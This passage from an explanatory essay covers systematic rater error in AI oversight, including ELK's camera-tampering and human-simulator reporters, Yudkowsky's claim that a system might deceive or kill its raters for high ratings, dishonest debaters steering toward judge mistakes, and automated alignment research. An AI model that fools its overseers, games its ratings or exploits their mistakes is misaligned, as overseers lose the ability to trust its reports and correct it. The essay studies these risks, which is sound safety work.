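0.02 × (mean difference in the unusual format) + 0.98 × (mean difference elsewhere)

If the judge's pass rate is 50 percentage points too high for answers in that format and the judge makes no net error elsewhere, the true overall correction is −1 point, but a plain average of the 200 differences would be −25 points.

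Separate estimates for each group also remain useful when training changes how often the policy produces each kind of answer. If the format grows from 2% to 40% of answers, the developer can reweight the group estimates to get a correction of −20 points without new labels, as long as the judge's error within each group has stayed the same. If the policy starts producing a new kind of answer that the judge overrates, the old labels won't cover it, and the developer will need trusted labels on the policy's latest answers.

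## What can be done when no trusted labels exist?

All the corrections in the last section need someone whose judgement is more accurate than the ordinary raters', and for some questions no such person exists. An AI system may produce a plan too complicated for any expert to follow, or a research result that every available reviewer would misjudge in the same way. The developer then faces the same attribution problem as the forecasters, but has no equivalent of a second instrument to check against.

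### Why a better learner copies more of the error

In a 2022 essay published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that human ratings are an unsafe basis for training very capable systems because raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings therefore also predicts their errors, and a system that searches for the highest predicted rating will favour outputs that people overrate. He expects a powerful enough system to kill the people who rate it, because deceiving or replacing them is another way to obtain high ratings.

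The first half of the argument can be checked with the earlier length example. Raters chose the longer response 57% of the time, while the true scores implied 38%. Per comparison, the average loss of a reward model with the true scores exceeds that of a model with the biased scores by

0.57 ln(0.57/0.38) + 0.43 ln(0.43/0.62) ≈ 0.074

After 100 comparisons, the biased model typically makes the recorded choices about 1,600 times as probable as the accurate model does. After 1,000, the factor is about 10³². A developer would need a very strong prior reason to favour the accurate model to outweigh that evidence. Random flips give no comparable advantage to a wrong ranking, because nothing in the responses predicts which labels they will affect.

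The second half also requires training to find the best predictor of the ratings and the policy to optimise very hard against it. In a discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter disputes that any flaw in the rewards must end up in the policy. Training strengthens whatever internal computations led to rewarded outputs. If rewards for honesty are usually correct, they might strengthen an honest computation, even though another computation would predict the rewards more exactly.

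### Reporting the truth or predicting the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates these two kinds of computation with an imaginary vault. An AI controls the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted video looks best. Some sequences produce a good-looking video by tampering with the camera. The AI must represent the tampering in some way to predict that video correctly, so the developers would like to ask it what is going on.

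They therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator converts the model's representation of the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

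| Case | Where the diamond is | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, nothing happens | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Training, obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training, the person is fooled | Gone | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |
| Later use, tampering nobody can see | Gone | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

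In the third row, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues write that, in some sense, learning the translator therefore requires labels with no systematic error. But they regard this as the lesser difficulty. Even without the third row, the two reporters fit the training data equally well, so the developer has no guarantee of getting the translator.

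A preference for simple models might not help either. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each large block and explain it in terms of objects that move or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, which grows in proportion to the object's size. A simulator only needs the people's own rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program, so penalising complexity would select the wrong reporter. The simulator may also need less computation.

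The three researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later held a prize competition for solutions. Some entries tried to catch human simulators by checking the reporter against additional tasks that involve predicting people. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could be so scrambled internally that it does badly on these tasks but still answers questions as a person would.

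Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mistakes in the labels, and suggest several ways to tolerate them:

- Penalise an answer only if a person considers it unambiguously worse than an alternative. Ordinary vagueness in human answers then no longer counts against the translator.
- Train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and discard the cases where the person becomes unsure.
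- Reduce the amount of data needed. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate far below 1 in 10,000 will usually leave no errors in the set.
- Find the few examples that most affect how the reporter answers difficult questions, and relabel or remove them.

These methods are good for dealing with rare mistakes but less convincing for a bias that most raters share. If such a bias makes 5% of 10,000 labels wrong, 500 examples favour the simulator, which is too many to treat as outliers. The critic could still help, but only if it points out the bias and the raters accept the criticism.

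### Can behaviour separate values from errors?

Observations of raters' choices, however many, are not enough alone to work out which choices reflect their values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns these values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The result is π, a complete description of what the person does in every situation, so

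p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores R and always produces π. Less extreme planners also work. Suppose a rater always chooses the longer of two answers. All of these explanations fit:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Length | Picks the better answer |
| Brevity | Picks the worse answer |
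| Nothing | Picks the longer answer out of habit |
| Accuracy | Mistakes length for accuracy |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observations can't rule out any row. Choosing the wrong row can also make an AI system perform badly. They apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an AI system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall any system could have.

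When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the person's policy π, so it can't be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π, which puts them among the simplest that fit. One has a planner that always produces π and a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that picks the most rewarding action at each moment and a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. A third makes that reward negative and has a planner that picks the least rewarding action, so the person always does what they value least.

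Whenever a planner p and a reward R explain a person's behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. The reversal takes only a few extra instructions, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what the person wants from what they want to avoid.

The paper's claim that sensible explanations are much more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that judging irrationality takes information that isn't in the behaviour. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate, for wine and for each person. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind when the questions come in a different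 order.

The theorem still applies if we ask people which of their choices were mistakes, because their replies are also behaviour. Someone still has to assume that the replies are closer to their values than the choices were. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They point out that people must already share some, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan also relied on an assumption, a realistic one about friction, to recover the efficiency of their machine. A developer might similarly assume that raters do not value length for its own sake. That assumption may be right, but the theorem means that no quantity of ratings can confirm it.

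### Strong models trained on weak labels

The arguments so far concern what a learner could do. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what one does when its supervisor is worse than it is. At OpenAI, they trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by

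performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The students consistently outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. This required an extra loss term that rewarded the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. Results were much worse for reward models, where students trained on a weaker model's preferences usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

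Burns and colleagues also used simple classifiers to compare kinds of label error. More data brought the student closer to the correct answers when the supervisor's mistakes were random flips, but taught the student to reproduce mistakes that followed from features it could also see. In another test, they added the supervisor's opinion to the text of every question, which made it trivial to copy. The student then recovered almost none of the gap, even with the added loss term.

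These tests are the most direct evidence that the asymmetry between random and systematic error applies to language models as well as to thermometers. They also qualify Yudkowsky's argument, because a student copies only the systematic errors that are easier for it to learn than the truth. It is uncertain whether human errors are of this kind, but there is reason to worry that they are, because a large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be able to imitate a person much more easily than GPT-4 could imitate GPT-2. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference between their experiment and the real problem.

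### Debates with a mistaken judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which one won. The models break a difficult claim into smaller ones until they reach questions that the judge can answer. A judge who cannot check a long proof may be able to check the one step they disagree about.

Asking the judge again removes only random mistakes. The debate can get past a systematic mistake only by reaching the right answer through other questions. A debater trained to win will try to prevent that, which is overoptimisation again, with the judge in place of the reward model. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of the questions that could come up, or 100 out of 10,000. If a dishonest debater can steer every argument to one of those 100, the judge will be wrong in every debate.

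A modified protocol is designed to tolerate such errors even when no one knows which questions they affect. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on a set of questions he names, as long as the set contains at most a fraction ε of all questions.

If Alice's case for a false claim relies on the judge's mistakes, Bob can defeat it by identifying the questions the judge gets wrong and substituting the right answers. But he can also substitute wrong answers to defeat a true claim, so Alice needs a case that survives any replacements he is allowed. Suppose she has five separate arguments for a true claim, and Bob must replace the answers to a different 0.5% of questions to break each one. If ε is 1%, he can break two, and the other three survive.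 If she has only one argument, he can break it, and the true claim loses. The protocol therefore protects against false claims but accepts fewer true ones.

Such a set of questions would be far too long for Bob to write out, so the developer instead saves a copy of Bob before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the copy decides whether Bob may replace the answer, and the developer resets the copy afterward. The developer also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't let Bob replace too many answers. However, the copy has to anticipate much of the debate, and nobody has yet shown how to avoid this. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability.

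The share ε of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very strange ones, all of which could belong to that 1%. Measuring ε on the questions that arise in debates is more relevant, and the developer can collect those questions, but without trusted labels nobody knows how often people are wrong about them.

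Developers can partly address this problem by having experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and counting how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. This underestimates the judge's error rate if the experts share some of its errors. If the experts correct the judge on 3% of questions and both are wrong on another 2%, the judge's true error rate is 5%. Developers can also raise ε until the system can no longer establish anything useful, then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection possible while keeping the system useful, but that may be less protection than they need.

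Narrow claims are a further difficulty. If the debate is about whether one particular program will ever stop running, but ε refers to questions about all possible programs, the questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total. Bob can then replace every answer that matters, and Alice loses even if she is right.

### People who check an AI's answer

A debate judge may also know or guess which answer the AI favours. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people checking an AI's work.

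In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. But a later analysis of the data found that on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each additional message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern suggests that questioning the model didn't produce the gains.

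Recchia and colleagues propose that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the others, scoring 47.5%, while the model gets 60% right both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person copies the model whenever they are unsure, they score 30 + 0.6 × 70, or 72%. This is better than either would do alone, although the person has caught no mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. Once a model knows everything the person knows, this strategy does no better than the model alone. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read, the researchers found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy.

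They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also read the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, people had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final estimates. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always right. Half the participants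 also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

| Strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always accept GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| Research without suggestions | 74% |
| Research with GPT-4's suggestions | 73% |

The two groups did not differ significantly, and neither did better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, people in both groups became more confident in its answer after researching it. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrong answers would help a non-expert find the truth.

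Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no contradiction. If 20 minutes of research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones, an answer that survives has an 83% chance of being right, up from 75%. But average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, because the research exposes some of them. Measured in log-odds, as in this study, a person who weighs evidence correctly should on average move away from wrong answers. The people in the study moved towards them, but they moved further towards right answers, so the research was of some use.

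The experiment included only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, all in specialised fields, and Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from their results about stronger methods such as debates with several turns. The finding is still worrying as evidence about raters. When raters who can't judge an answer trust the model, their labels repeat any mistake the model made, so the labels are most likely to be wrong where the model needs correcting.

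### Errors in automated alignment research

Some researchers hope that AI systems will solve these problems. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that people don't need a permanent solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, as long as they can build an automated alignment researcher good enough to help with the rest of the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this plan could fail even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

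In this version of the plan, each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next generation is safe. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other tasks have no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors when judging them. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model implies about a large, dangerous one.

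Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors on such tasks to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because of training. Suppose reviewers can recognise 80% of the kinds of mistake an agent makes. If training on their feedback removes all of those, later reviews will find nothing wrong, even though the other 20% remain. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, produce more research than people can read carefully, and eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

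The agents' errors would also be correlated, because copies of one model share parameters and training data. Human reviewers share biases too, and so do studies that use the same methods. A safety assessment that treats the results as independent can be badly wrong even if every study is sound.

For example, suppose that before any research a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten studies each have a 90% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is not, and all ten turn out favourable. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose that all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is safe. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, and a hundred more favourable studies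 that rely on the same assumption would barely change them.

In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an aether after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, developers can't count on later work to expose errors in alignment safely, because the first clear sign of a mistaken safety assessment might be a catastrophe.

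Agents may also help to choose the measures they optimise. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents already search for training methods that score well on the performance gap recovered, a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced. People designed that measure. If agents design the next one and people miss a flaw in it, all the research that optimises for it will inherit the flaw.

Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about part of the work. Much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to learn how to check AI work, since being unable to check it would hold back automation in many fields. But Carlsmith adds that mistakes in those fields may be less serious than mistakes in alignment research, some of which may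 be especially hard to evaluate.

The two essays disagree more about what people need to conclude from experiments than about the experiments themselves. Reviewers may well be able to tell whether an experiment on a small model measured what it claims to measure. But the safety assessment also depends on whether the result will hold for a more capable model, which no experiment on the small model settles. Carlsmith's hope is therefore most plausible for the early stages of automation, when the conclusions don't go far beyond the evidence.

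Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly, but think neither is ready to use. The first is to train them on related tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new tests. But checking whether it has requires someone who can judge the new tests. The second is to break the difficult task into easier pieces, as debate does. Some pieces will still require judgement, and existing methods can't combine pieces whose uncertainties are correlated.

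They propose testing both approaches on questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants don't. Non-experts could supervise an agent on problems that an expert can mark, or agents could tackle research problems that scientists solved after the agents' training data ended. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another to find. These are parameter recovery tests for supervision, and they have the same limitation as the forest experiments. The tests can show that a method fails to detect errors of a known kind, but a method that passes could still miss errors that no expert has recognised.
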